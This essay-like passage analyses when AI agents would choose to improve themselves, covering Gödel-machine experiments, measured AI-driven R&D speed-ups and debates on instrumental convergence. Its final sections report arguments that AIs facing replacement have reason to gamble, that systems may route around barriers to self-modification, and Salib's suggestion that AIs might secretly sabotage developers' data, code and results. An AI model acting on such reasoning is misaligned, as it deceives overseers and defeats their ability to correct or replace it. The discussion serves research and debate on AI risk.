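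Schmidhuber describes all the machine's metalevels as collapsed into one, because the machine can rewrite the part of itself that evaluates rewrites. This deals with the regress of thinking about thinking only once the machine is running. It starts by searching for proofs because its designer built it to, and at that point it has no proof that the search is worth its time.

That search could take a very long time. It divides its time among possible proof-writing programs, giving more to those its designer considered more likely. Schmidhuber proves that it takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest suitable program would. But if that program is 100 bits long and every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the constant is around 10³⁰.

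The machine also has to ignore improvements that it can't prove are beneficial. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even unlimited computing power would not remove this restriction. A real machine will miss every improvement whose proof is too long for its time and memory. Its guarantee also depends on its axioms being true, because a valid proof from a false description of the world can lead it to make a harmful rewrite.

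### Testing in place of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, arguing that in practice nobody can prove that a typical change to an AI system will help. For example, a tool for running tests sounds useful for a program that writes software, but it may hinder one designed for a different set-up.

The system begins with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent studies records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, leaving the language model unchanged. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works and can still edit code.

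After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The changes also helped when the agent ran on other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

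Test scores can mislead because the best-scoring version ranks first partly through luck. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full set, while the original agent's score hardly differed between the two. About a third of the apparent gain therefore disappeared on the larger set.

Whether the improvement was a good investment depends on how many tasks the agent does afterwards. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and a lot of paid computing. If that run cost as much as 3,000 solved tasks are worth, and the improved agent solved 30 more tasks per hundred, the run would pay for itself after 10,000 tasks. It would take longer if the improved agent's extra attempts made each task more expensive.

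The experiment also tested whether improvements help an agent make further improvements. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, progress soon slowed, and the full system did better. Keeping an archive of earlier versions also helped. A system that built only on the latest version did worse overall, and two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents.

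The A-or-B example shows how a change with no immediate benefit can be worth making. Suppose an agent's verdicts are right only half the time. One course costs 1 and raises this to 60%, which doesn't improve any decision. A second course also costs 1 and raises it to 80%, but the agent must take the first course before the second. An agent that judges each course by its immediate effect never takes the first, although the two together recover their cost after 20 decisions. The myopic policy makes the same mistake about computations.

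Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found this problem in practice. The scores that earlier systems had used to decide which agents to develop further had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with how well those agents' descendants eventually did. The paper's own system rates an agent by the pooled test results of its whole line of descent, which gave correlations of 0.63 and 0.78. This system solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks, slightly more than the 32 and 30 solved by the two earlier methods, and used less than half the processor time.

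*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent, before changing its code, compares its failures on several tasks or compares its own attempt at a task with that of an agent from another line. The system raised the Polyglot score of a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model. Further improvements to that agent can add at most 6.7 points on this test.

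All these systems aim to score well on a fixed test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) points out that this leaves them open to changes that raise the score without improving the work. It lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, subject to a check against known right answers. Testing also takes time, and *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) looks at scoring code changes before running them, which is metareasoning about which improvements to try.

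Wang and colleagues note that Schmidhuber's machine has a single life in which the search for improvements takes time away from earning rewards. In their own setting, only the final agent's score counts, so an agent loses nothing by spending its whole budget on self-improvement. Their experiments therefore show that self-improvement is possible, but don't test whether an agent with other things to do would choose it.

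### Who makes the investment

AI companies now make this kind of investment on a large scale. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

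*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

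The share due to AI is in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it is below 50%, because a company whose researchers get more done also has reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

In this model, if AI quadruples the labour but computing stays the same, progress is only 2.1 times as fast, because the company has to wait for machines to test the extra ideas. To make progress four times as fast, it would have to quadruple both labour and computing.

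On either estimate, Anthropic is the investor. It decides to use its models for research, pays for the computing, expects to benefit from the results, and can spread the cost over an enormous number of later uses. Its behaviour is good evidence that better reasoning is valuable to an organisation with many plans, but not that the models want to improve. A model that fixes a training program for Anthropic is doing the job it was given, just as it would be if it fixed a payroll program.

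The same is true of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues' outer program chooses which agent to change, prompts it to propose an improvement, and gives it that proposal as a task. The agents cannot alter this program. A model that pursued self-improvement to serve its goal would have to act differently from one that merely follows instructions, for instance by giving up progress on an assigned task to improve itself.

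## Whether almost any goal gives a reason to think better

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argue that a capable agent would try to improve its own mind even if nobody told it to, and almost whatever its final goal. Put together, their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. The agent takes the actions that it expects to serve its final goal best.
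2. Better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, so it makes the agent more likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is.
3. The agent can change its own software or hardware.
4. Such a change lasts, so it helps with every later decision.
5. Therefore, agents with very different final goals will try to improve their reasoning.

Omohundro puts the conclusion more strongly than Bostrom does. He says in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a system that makes its algorithms more efficient "is going to have better performance forever", so almost every powerful system will want to do it. Bostrom expects cognitive enhancement to become a goal for "many types of intelligent agent", but lists exceptions.

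The first four steps show at most that a better mind has gross value, which is its value before subtracting what the agent gives up to get it. Whether an agent will try to get one depends on what it has to give up and how many decisions it has left, as in the investment formula. An improvement might also alter the goal itself, and Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AI systems may not want to improve themselves.

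Omohundro's second argument starts from the danger of having inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, and a rival could charge for each leg. Rivals exploit only the weaknesses they have found, but a system that can inspect its own code could look for all its weaknesses. Omohundro expects it to remove every one "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

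Bostrom points out that an agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, loses little by having inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of fixing them. If an inconsistency would lose the agent 100 to a bookmaker, and the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting one, fixing the inconsistency is worth 0.1, so the agent shouldn't pay 1 to do it.

### Advisers, sea squirts and chosen ignorance

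Bostrom's first exception is an agent with reliable expert advice. Suppose the agent in the A-or-B example can consult a free adviser who is right about B 90% of the time. Training that raised the agent's accuracy from 60% to 80% was worth 0.10 per decision when it had only its own judgment, but it is worth nothing once the agent has the adviser, provided that the two make their mistakes independently. If the adviser favours B and the trained agent doesn't, B is still worth about 0.69, which is more than A's 0.6. If the agent favours B and the adviser doesn't, B is worth only about 0.31. The agent should therefore follow the adviser in both cases, though it still needs enough judgment to recognise a good adviser.

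Knowledge and intelligence also take time and effort to acquire, and then they take storage and processing to keep. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt. Its larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. A brain uses energy every day, and an animal that will never move again has few decisions left to use it on. (Bostrom adds that academics sometimes notice something similar in colleagues who get tenure.)

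Some agents want not to know certain things. Others gain from ignorance because of how people react to them. A negotiator who doesn't know the highest price her employer would pay can't reveal it by accident. As Bostrom notes, the usual proof that information never hurts covers neither case.

Bostrom says that all of these exceptions often apply to humans, who ignore most of the information around them and rely on other people's skills for nearly everything.

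### Where the argument is strongest

Bostrom also says that a rational agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly if its final goal were "fairly unbounded" and it were in a position to become the first superintelligence. Becoming the first might let it shape the whole future as it likes.

Suppose a machine will make a million paper clips if it carries on as it is, and 10¹⁵ if it gains control of everything. If it values every clip equally, an extra one-in-a-billion chance of control is worth a million clips, as much as all its expected output. A machine that wants only a million clips would give up none of them for the same chance. Enhancement is enormously valuable to the first machine because its goal has no upper limit and it has an unusual opportunity to gain control. An agent with the same unlimited goal but far stronger rivals might have no such opportunity, however well it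 reasoned.

Bostrom then tries to show that even a modest goal can lead to unlimited activity. In his example, an agent wants to make exactly 32 paper clips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent will keep checking as long as nothing else has a higher expected utility.

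The agent has reason to keep checking for much longer if checks use no resources than if they use very few. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 1% chance that its clips are faulty, each check catches a fault 90% of the time, checks err independently, and the agent can repair any fault it finds. If each check uses resources worth a millionth of the finished task's value, the agent should run four. If each check uses a millionth of those resources, it should run ten, only six more. If checks used no resources, there would be no limit on how many it had reason to run.

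Checks with no downside may be rare, even for an agent that cares only about its clips. Handling a clip might bend it, and a building full of computers might catch fire or attract people who take the clips away. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of permanently ruining the task, the agent is back to four checks. Bostrom's example is valid, but it describes an agent with no other use for its resources and no risk in using them.

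### Six goals

The argument is about "almost any" goal, so the table applies it to several. The milk example comes from Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, a philosophical paper that tests Bostrom's thesis with decision theory. The fifth goal resembles an exception in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, which mentions agents that want to use as few resources as possible or to be as unintelligent as possible.

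| Goal | At stake in thinking better | Cost of thinking | Horizon | Reason to think? | Reason to improve its mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch milk as soon as possible | A few minutes | Delays the milk | One trip | Briefly | No, unless it takes moments |
| Win one game within a minute | The game | Seconds on the clock | One minute | Yes, while the result is in doubt | Only if it takes a few seconds |
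| Make 32 paper clips | A small chance of a fault | Very little once the clips exist | Until the agent is sure enough | Yes, to check them | Hardly any, unless checking is free |
| Make as many clips as possible | Extra output every day | Clips not made meanwhile | Many years | Yes | Yes, until near the end |
| Use as little computation as possible | Less computation later | Computation itself | While the agent runs | Only to find a way to run less | No |
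| Remain ignorant of a fact | Staying ignorant | Risk of working the fact out | While the agent exists | Yes, about what to avoid | Some abilities help and others hurt |

Gallow says that the milk-fetcher shouldn't enhance its cognition, because you would only wait longer for the milk. But it should still do some thinking. Suppose the near shop is a 10-minute trip, but there is a 30% chance that it is closed, in which case the agent has to go elsewhere and the whole trip takes 30 minutes. A farther shop is certainly open and takes 18 minutes. Heading straight for the near shop takes 16 minutes on average. If the agent first spends a minute working out from the date whether that shop will be open, the average falls to 13.4 minutes. Perfect judgment about the two shops, acquired instantly, would save only 3.6 minutes on average, so improving the agent's judgment isn't worthwhile if it takes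 longer than that.

Improvement can be worthwhile even over a short horizon. In the one-minute game, an agent that could move to a processor twice as fast would get more thinking done before time ran out if the move took less than 30 seconds. The same arithmetic applies to the long clip-making job. If the machine has to stop work for 30 days to learn a method that raises its output by 10%, it will make more clips in total when the job has more than 330 days left to run.

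The fifth goal is a less clear counterexample than it looks, because it can also give a machine reason to think. If a machine idles at 1,000 operations a second and could work out how to switch itself off with 10,000 operations, it would save that many in its first ten seconds off. If the goal covers everybody's computation and not just its own, the machine has reason to think very hard about how to switch off the world's computers.

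Whether better thinking helps with the last goal depends on the type of ability. Someone who has recorded a football match and doesn't want to know the score needs to work out which friends and websites to avoid. But being better at reading faces could spoil the match, because a friend's expression might reveal the result.

All six goals can give some reason to think, but only the fourth gives a strong, lasting and general reason to acquire a better mind. Choosing other goals could change this proportion, so it shouldn't be read as a general rate of one in six.

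### Goals drawn at random

Gallow deals with this problem by drawing the agent's desires at random, but first separates two claims in Bostrom's definition. The first is that certain things would be useful to have, and the second is that it would be rational to pursue them. Only the second predicts what an agent will do. In Gallow's example, becoming a billionaire would help with many aims, but it isn't worth the time it would take, and the attempt would probably fail.

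Some defenders answer that improvement would have little downside for a superintelligence. Bostrom argues similarly that once self-copying machines make matter easy to gather, even an agent that cares only about its home planet might use them, partly to build computers that calculate better uses for that planet. Gallow objects that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so nobody can call it small without assuming something about the agent's desires. This is correct, and an agent could hate building computers. But the main downside of thinking is usually that the agent loses the chance to do something else for its goal, and better technology does reduce that loss for many goals.

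In Gallow's model, an agent has a utility for each world, meaning each complete way things could go. An action's expected utility is the average of these utilities, weighted by how probable each world is if the agent takes that action. Gallow draws the utilities independently, all with the same average and each as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it. The difference between the expected utilities of any two actions is then equally likely to be positive or negative. If an agent can only study for a year or get on with its task, studying has the higher expected utility exactly half the time.

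With three or more actions, the odds can differ. If the values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of A has a standard deviation of

σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

This is largest when A has a certain result. An action whose expected value varies more across random desires is best more often, and also worst more often, so an agent with random desires is slightly more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. For example, suppose one action has a certain result, and each of two courses of study leads with equal probability to any of four futures. The agent picks the certain action about 40% of the time and each course about 30%. Gallow suspects that enhancement leaves more to chance, because the agent can't foresee the choices it will make with a better mind. If so, there is a slight bias against enhancement.

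But in the same example the agent takes one course or the other 60% of the time. Critics of Gallow make this kind of point. They argue that what matters is whether most of the best plans begin with an improvement, and that comparing one complete plan with another doesn't answer that. They also object that Gallow's models contain no action like enhancement, which would make all the agent's later actions more effective.

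In a simple model, almost any goal gives an agent reason to think better. The agent has a random preference about whether each of 100 lamps should be on, but it doesn't know which position of each lamp's two-way switch turns the lamp on. It has ten turns, and in each it can work out one switch and set it correctly. Alternatively, it can spend the first turn learning a method that lets it work out and set ten switches per turn. Without the method, it sets 10 lamps correctly and gets about half of the other 90 right by luck, for a total of about 55. With the method, it sets 90 correctly and gets about 95 right in total. Nearly every agent that cares about the lamps should therefore learn the method, even though every pattern of lamps is equally likely to be its favourite.

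Gallow's own results seem to favour the method here. Besides the bias towards leaving less to chance, Gallow finds a bias towards actions that lead to more choices later. For example, if an agent can take today's prize or wait and choose one of nine others, an agent with random desires will prefer to wait 90% of the time, because the best of the ten is probably not today's. Learning to read the switches gives the agent more informed choices, and a plan for setting 90 lamps leaves less to chance than a plan for setting ten. In other cases enhancement may open up more choices but make the results less predictable, and Gallow's theorems don't settle which bias is then stronger. Gallow adds that more choices aren't always welcome, because they take more deliberation.

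The deeper disagreement is about what a random goal is. Because Gallow draws the value of each world independently, an agent that loves a world with 32 clips in a box may hate the same world with the box an inch to the left. Critics reply that similar worlds should usually get similar values, and that few things people would call goals are as erratic as Gallow's draws. But Gallow has a good reason for considering whole histories and not just final results. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might dislike interrupting the calculation to improve itself, and a model based only on final results would leave this out.

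So Gallow's theorem refutes the idea that rationality by itself favours enhancement in every decision, but it does not show that enhancement is unlikely when a better method helps with everything the agent does afterwards.

Another formal model is even less informative about thinking. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide a universe into regions and prove that, under certain conditions, an agent will take resources from a region it doesn't care about when it can use them to get better results elsewhere. Their agent takes the best possible strategy without having to work it out, so a faster computer couldn't help it decide. They leave the incentives to gain computing power, learn difficult logical truths and become more rational for later work on agents with limited reasoning.

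### How many agents would pay for better judgment

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats thinking as a form of power. An agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Tarsney treats a cognitive improvement that gets more out of existing evidence as free information. In the A-or-B example, an agent with no verdict can choose A or B. With a verdict, it can also choose "B if the verdict is favourable, otherwise A", and it can still ignore the verdict. The verdict adds an option without removing any, which is the idea behind Good's theorem.

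Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose a position with a strictly larger set of lotteries than one with the smaller set. This choice is not certain, because the extra lotteries may be no better by the agent's own standards. For example, the 60% verdict on B adds a lottery, but an agent that values A at 0.6 gains nothing from it.

An agent with a different value for A might have reason to think more. Suppose many agents face this choice, B is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 to each of them, and their values for A are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A verdict on B that is right with probability q can change an agent's choice if its value for A lies between 1 − q and q. If getting the verdict lowers an agent's payoff by c, the share of agents that should get it is 2q − 1 − 4c, or zero if that is negative.

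| How often the verdict is right | Share that gain if it is free | Share that should pay 0.05 | Share that should pay 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | none | none |
| 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 100% | all | 80% | 60% |

In this example, the claim that almost any goal gives a reason to think better holds when perfect judgment takes no resources to acquire, but it fails in most of the table's other cases. Agents with many such decisions ahead could spread the resources needed for a lasting improvement across them, which would raise the numbers for that improvement. The numbers would be lower for agents that can't tell when to ignore a bad verdict, since they don't get the larger set of lotteries that Tarsney assumes.

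Tarsney accepts that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, as when an agent spends money to become cleverer. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank all such options and predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer.

The proof compares two abilities. With four possible outcomes, for example, the first ability lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one is certain to get an outcome it likes with the first ability, and has a 5/6 chance with the second. An agent that is happy with only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it with the first ability and a 1/2 chance with the second. We can't say which ability a random agent will probably want unless we know which type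 of agent is more common.

Minds can also improve in these two directions. An agent that is easy to please would choose to get better at spotting disasters, while one that is hard to please would choose to get better at finding rare, brilliant plans. So even if both want to think better, they may not want the same changes, and either might prefer to keep its money.

These difficulties matter much less when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning it could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that this chance would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless their prospects are already very good or they would lose a great deal by trying. This situation is close to Bostrom's strong case, and thinking has great value in it when thinking is the way to get such power. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict much less in a world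 of many agents with comparable strength.

### Useful, pursued, or pursued at any price

Gallow's two claims are that something would help agents with many different goals to succeed, and that many agents are likely to pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future in an existential catastrophe. Arguments about AI catastrophe need this third claim, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments don't establish it.

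Money is useful for many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Similarly, an agent with several goals has to weigh the benefit of more computing power against the harm that getting it would do to everything else it values, so it might rent a faster machine but refuse to steal one.

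Thorstad discusses Stuart Russell's example of a system that gives no weight to that harm. A superintelligent system, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives every living person tumours because this is the fastest way to test its drugs. The information is extremely valuable for the goal, which leaves out what the experiment does to people. GPT-4o refused and gave moral reasons when Thorstad put this plan to it. Its answer is evidence that it understood the request better than Russell's imaginary system does, but weak evidence about what a powerful agent would do, because a model can describe good behaviour without behaving that way.

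Defenders of the catastrophic claim can reply that a goal chosen at random would almost never include human welfare. A theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) relies on a similar idea. If we shuffle an agent's values among the possible states, at least as many shufflings favour keeping more options open as favour the reverse. Thorstad answers that we can't infer from such shufflings how a trained agent will behave. Mathematically, a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could have had the opposite values, but it doesn't follow that this could easily have happened.

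Thorstad also shows that counting options can give silly results. His example replaces the state in which an agent is shut down with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If the network is big enough, the theorem favours entering it, though a sensible agent would presumably see that the options there are all much alike. The same applies to the thoughts available to a mind. There are always more digits of π to calculate, but a mind gains nothing from being able to calculate them unless it has some use for them.

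Thorstad's objections are strongest against the catastrophic claim. They only slightly weaken the modest claim that agents with long-term goals will often find extra thinking worth a reasonable amount of time and computation.

### What a drive would be

Omohundro calls the tendency to self-improve a drive, and defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge that people feel and sometimes resist through willpower. Most people have good reason to fill in their tax returns, for example, but we would not say they have a drive to do it.

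Another problem with the definition is that the agent that fetches the milk has no tendency to improve itself, even though nobody has counteracted one. The trip is so short that the improvement would have negative value, so the agent has no reason to make it. An adviser, a high price or an approaching deadline can remove the reason in the same way.

One could instead describe the drive as a constant readiness to improve whenever improving is worthwhile. This fits the theory, but it adds nothing to the argument's first step, that the agent does whatever best serves its goal. It also assumes that the agent keeps checking whether improving is worthwhile, which a bounded-optimal program may not do.

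The name better fits a trained habit of acquiring computing power, whether or not doing so is still worthwhile. But such a habit comes from the agent's history, so we can't predict it by reasoning from the agent's goals.

The meaning of "drive" affects Omohundro's claim about preventing self-improvement. In the talk, Omohundro predicts that an intelligent system will treat any barrier as a problem to solve. If its designers make it dislike changing its own code, it may build another agent to do the forbidden computing, or add a new layer of software and change that. This is plausible if the dislike is narrow and the gains are large. But getting round a barrier also uses resources. Suppose an agent loses 5 by training and gains 6 from it over 60 decisions. If getting round a barrier loses it another 2, the training is no longer worthwhile. Over 600 decisions the agent gains 60, so the barrier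 would have to add more than 55 to the loss to have the same effect.

The word "reason" is also ambiguous. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, by Sharadin, starts from the common view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals. Sharadin argues that Bostrom's conclusion about resources depends on what "promotes" means, and that two leading accounts of promotion both undermine it. In the case of thinking, having "a reason" can mean having some reason or having enough. An agent may have some reason to study, because studying would help, but a better reason not to, because it would take too long. Almost any goal could therefore give an agent some reason to study without leading it to study at all.

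An experiment could test whether an agent takes improvements out of habit or because it has calculated that they are worthwhile. The experimenter would give an AI agent an ordinary task and access to more computing power or better tools, without mentioning that it could use them. The experimenter would then vary the price and the number of decisions still to come, and record how often the agent took the improvement. If training costs 5 and adds 0.10 per decision, an agent that weighs the two should start to accept it when about 50 decisions remain. Most of the small language models that Li, Chen and colleagues tested ignored both the price and the time left. An agent that took the training with only ten decisions left would have something like a drive in the everyday sense, and that drive would make it worse at achieving its goal.

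## Whether a more intelligent successor would keep the goal

The investment formula counts every later decision as a gain for the agent's present goal, which is right only if the improved agent still has that goal. If a machine whose goal is to collect paper clips retrains itself and ends up with the goal of collecting steel, it has spent its resources on getting better at collecting steel.

Salib, a law professor, argued in 2024 that this risk would lead many AI systems to leave themselves alone. The argument goes roughly like this:

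1. Any level of ability can go with almost any goal, so a stronger system may not share the goals of whoever made it.
2. A stronger system with different goals is dangerous to its maker, because it competes for resources and resists attempts to switch it off.
3. Nobody knows how to make sure that a stronger system has the intended goals, a problem that researchers call alignment.
4. All this is as true when the maker is an AI as when it is a person.
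5. So an AI that understands the danger has the same reason for caution that people have, and may decline to improve itself.

Salib assumes the first three steps, which are the usual argument that advanced AI threatens people. Anyone who thinks alignment is easy can therefore reject the conclusion.

### Why copying the goal may not work

An AI and its successor can be rivals even if they have the same objective. An AI does seem to have an advantage over people, because it could give its successor the objective its developers wrote for its training. But if that objective gives the AI credit only for clips it makes itself, a successor with a copy gets credit only for its own clips. Salib expects goals of this kind to be typical, because a system rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a clip would learn very little.

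The two systems could instead share a single objective and get credit together. But a trained system may not care about its objective. In an experiment that Salib describes, a system earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so picking up every key helped it earn more. When the researchers put the system in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It had learned to value collecting keys, which had only gone along with the reward in training.

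A machine that learned to make paperclips by bending wire might come to value bending. If it trains a successor on the same objective, the successor may discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more clips but fail by the first machine's standards. To pass on its real goal, the first machine would have to find that goal among billions of parameters, and it may be no better at interpreting them than people are.

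### An earlier economic model

Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a similar result with an economic model in which a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one. An agent that switches on an AI loses control of its resources if three conditions hold: the two have different interests, the AI ends up stronger, and the AI wants more than it could take from the agents no stronger than the one that switched it on.

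Gans assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on specialist AIs, and that gaining power takes a specialist in power. A clip-maker can foresee that such a specialist would use all the resources to gain more power and leave none for clips, so it never switches one on. Telling the specialist to hand over what it gains doesn't solve the problem, because the specialist can never be quite sure that it has enough power to finish the job.

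The clip-maker does switch on research AIs, since they gain no power and it can cut off their resources. So Gans's machine forgoes power but still spends resources on better methods, which is a kind of thinking. The result depends on the assumption about specialists. Gans accepts that an AI might take everything if it could improve itself directly and hold its later self to the original goal. Salib considers the model's assumptions debatable and does not rely on them.

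### How much risk is worth taking

A risk of losing the goal doesn't always justify refusing to change. Suppose an agent expects a result of V if it stays as it is, V + G if a change succeeds, and L if the change loses its goal. All three measure how well the world turns out by its present goal. If the chance of loss is p, the agent should accept the change when

(1 − p)(V + G) + pL > V

which is the same as

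p < G/(V + G − L)

| Expected result now | After a successful change | After losing the goal | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 89% |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 | 44% |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 67% |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | 5.6% |

The third row might describe a successor that values clips of every kind and so still bends some wire.

The essay *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* makes much the same argument as Salib, but concludes that an agent shouldn't improve itself unless it can guarantee that the result will share its goals. That is too strict, because an agent with a 50% chance of success should accept a 10% risk that the result won't share its goals if improving itself would raise that chance to 90%.

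Agents with the worst prospects have the most reason to gamble. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month, or to block what it wants, has little to lose. An agent that is already doing well has more to lose, so it is cautious.

Self-improvement may also take many steps. Suppose an agent's expected result starts at 0.50, and each change adds 0.04 if the agent's goal survives but carries a separate 5% risk of losing the goal and, with it, the entire result. The agent should make seven changes, which bring the result to 0.78 if the goal survives, and then stop, because an eighth would be worth making only if its risk were below about 4.9%. The goal has about a 70% chance of surviving all seven changes, so the series raises the expected result from 0.50 to only 0.545. If each change carried an 8% risk, the agent shouldn't make even the first.

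All of this requires the agent to estimate p with its current intelligence. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares asking people to judge the plans of a vastly more capable AI to asking a dog whether to move to Japan or to Turkey. An AI inspecting plans for its own successor might be just as unable to judge them.

The risk may also depend on the goal. A simple goal could be easier to copy and check than a complicated one. Suppose a change would raise two agents from 0.80 to 0.90, so each should accept a risk of up to 11%. If the risk is 2% for a clip-maker and 20% for an agent that cares about human welfare, only the clip-maker should go ahead, even though we would prefer that the other agent did. However, a goal that is simple to describe may still be hard to find in a trained network, so the clip-maker's advantage isn't certain.

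### Which ability comes first

According to Salib, whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognise the risk, and align a stronger system with its own goals.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Salib's first estimate of the danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves itself, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
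| Improve, align, recognise | Improves itself without pausing | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because it runs from the easiest ability to the hardest. To recognise the risk, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have others. To improve itself on purpose, it needs that understanding and the ability to do research beyond the state of the art. Alignment is harder still if most ways of building a stronger system produce one with the wrong goals. Almost everyone understands the risk well enough to follow the plot of *Terminator 2*, but only a few people can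 advance AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs control whether it continues. Salib is also less worried about the dangerous orderings than the table suggests, because if AIs could typically learn alignment before self-improvement, alignment would have to be the easier problem. People can already improve AI, so they could then be expected to solve alignment soon too.

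The argument is weakest where it moves from recognising a risk to acting on it. Salib notes that GPT-4 could readily explain the danger that one AI poses to another. But the models that took Fan and colleagues' mathematics exams could read the point values and hardly used them. People also build stronger AI systems despite understanding the argument about AI risk.

A system may also improve itself without considering its goals. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote their own code because an outer program gave them the task. Salib leaves such tools out of the argument, since they don't pursue goals of their own. That is reasonable, but the argument then doesn't cover the main kind of AI-assisted improvement under way now.

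### Rivals and developers

Competition can make self-improvement worth the risk even for a cautious agent. Suppose two AIs each expect a value of 0.85 if neither improves itself. An AI that improves itself has a 30% chance of losing its goal and getting nothing, and otherwise gets 0.90, so it expects 0.63 whatever its rival does. If only its rival improves, it gets 0.20. Each AI should therefore do what it expects the other to do.

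Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, and which one the two sides reach depends on whether they trust each other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer recounts that at a meeting on AI safety in October 2026, some people described the race to build self-improving AI as a Prisoner's Dilemma and others disagreed. Salib suggests that a stag hunt may be the better description, and that stag hunts may be somewhat easier to resolve.

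Salib also thinks AIs could resolve a collective action problem more easily than people can. They might show each other their code, exact copies might predict each other's choices, and there may be very few AIs at first. But Salib acknowledges that showing code helps only if the other side can understand it. An AI that could read a rival's goals from its parameters could probably check its own successor in the same way, and would then have much less reason to hold back or to need its rivals' cooperation.

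Salib also suggests that AIs might stop people from building stronger systems by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or producing false results. AIs would have an extra motive, because developers tend to stop running old models when they have better ones. Salib presents this as a way that AIs might save humanity from itself, but AIs secretly sabotaging their developers is also one of the things people fear from AI.

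Developers may make the change themselves. Conitzer writes that AI companies are starting to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which each system designs a better one, and that a company called Recursive is devoted to it. Conitzer also asked an ordinary AI system to train the largest language model it could. The system did so without further help, and when Conitzer asked for improvements, it tried many, apparently with some success. Its cooperation is only weak evidence about Salib's argument, because the new model was far too weak to threaten anyone's goals.

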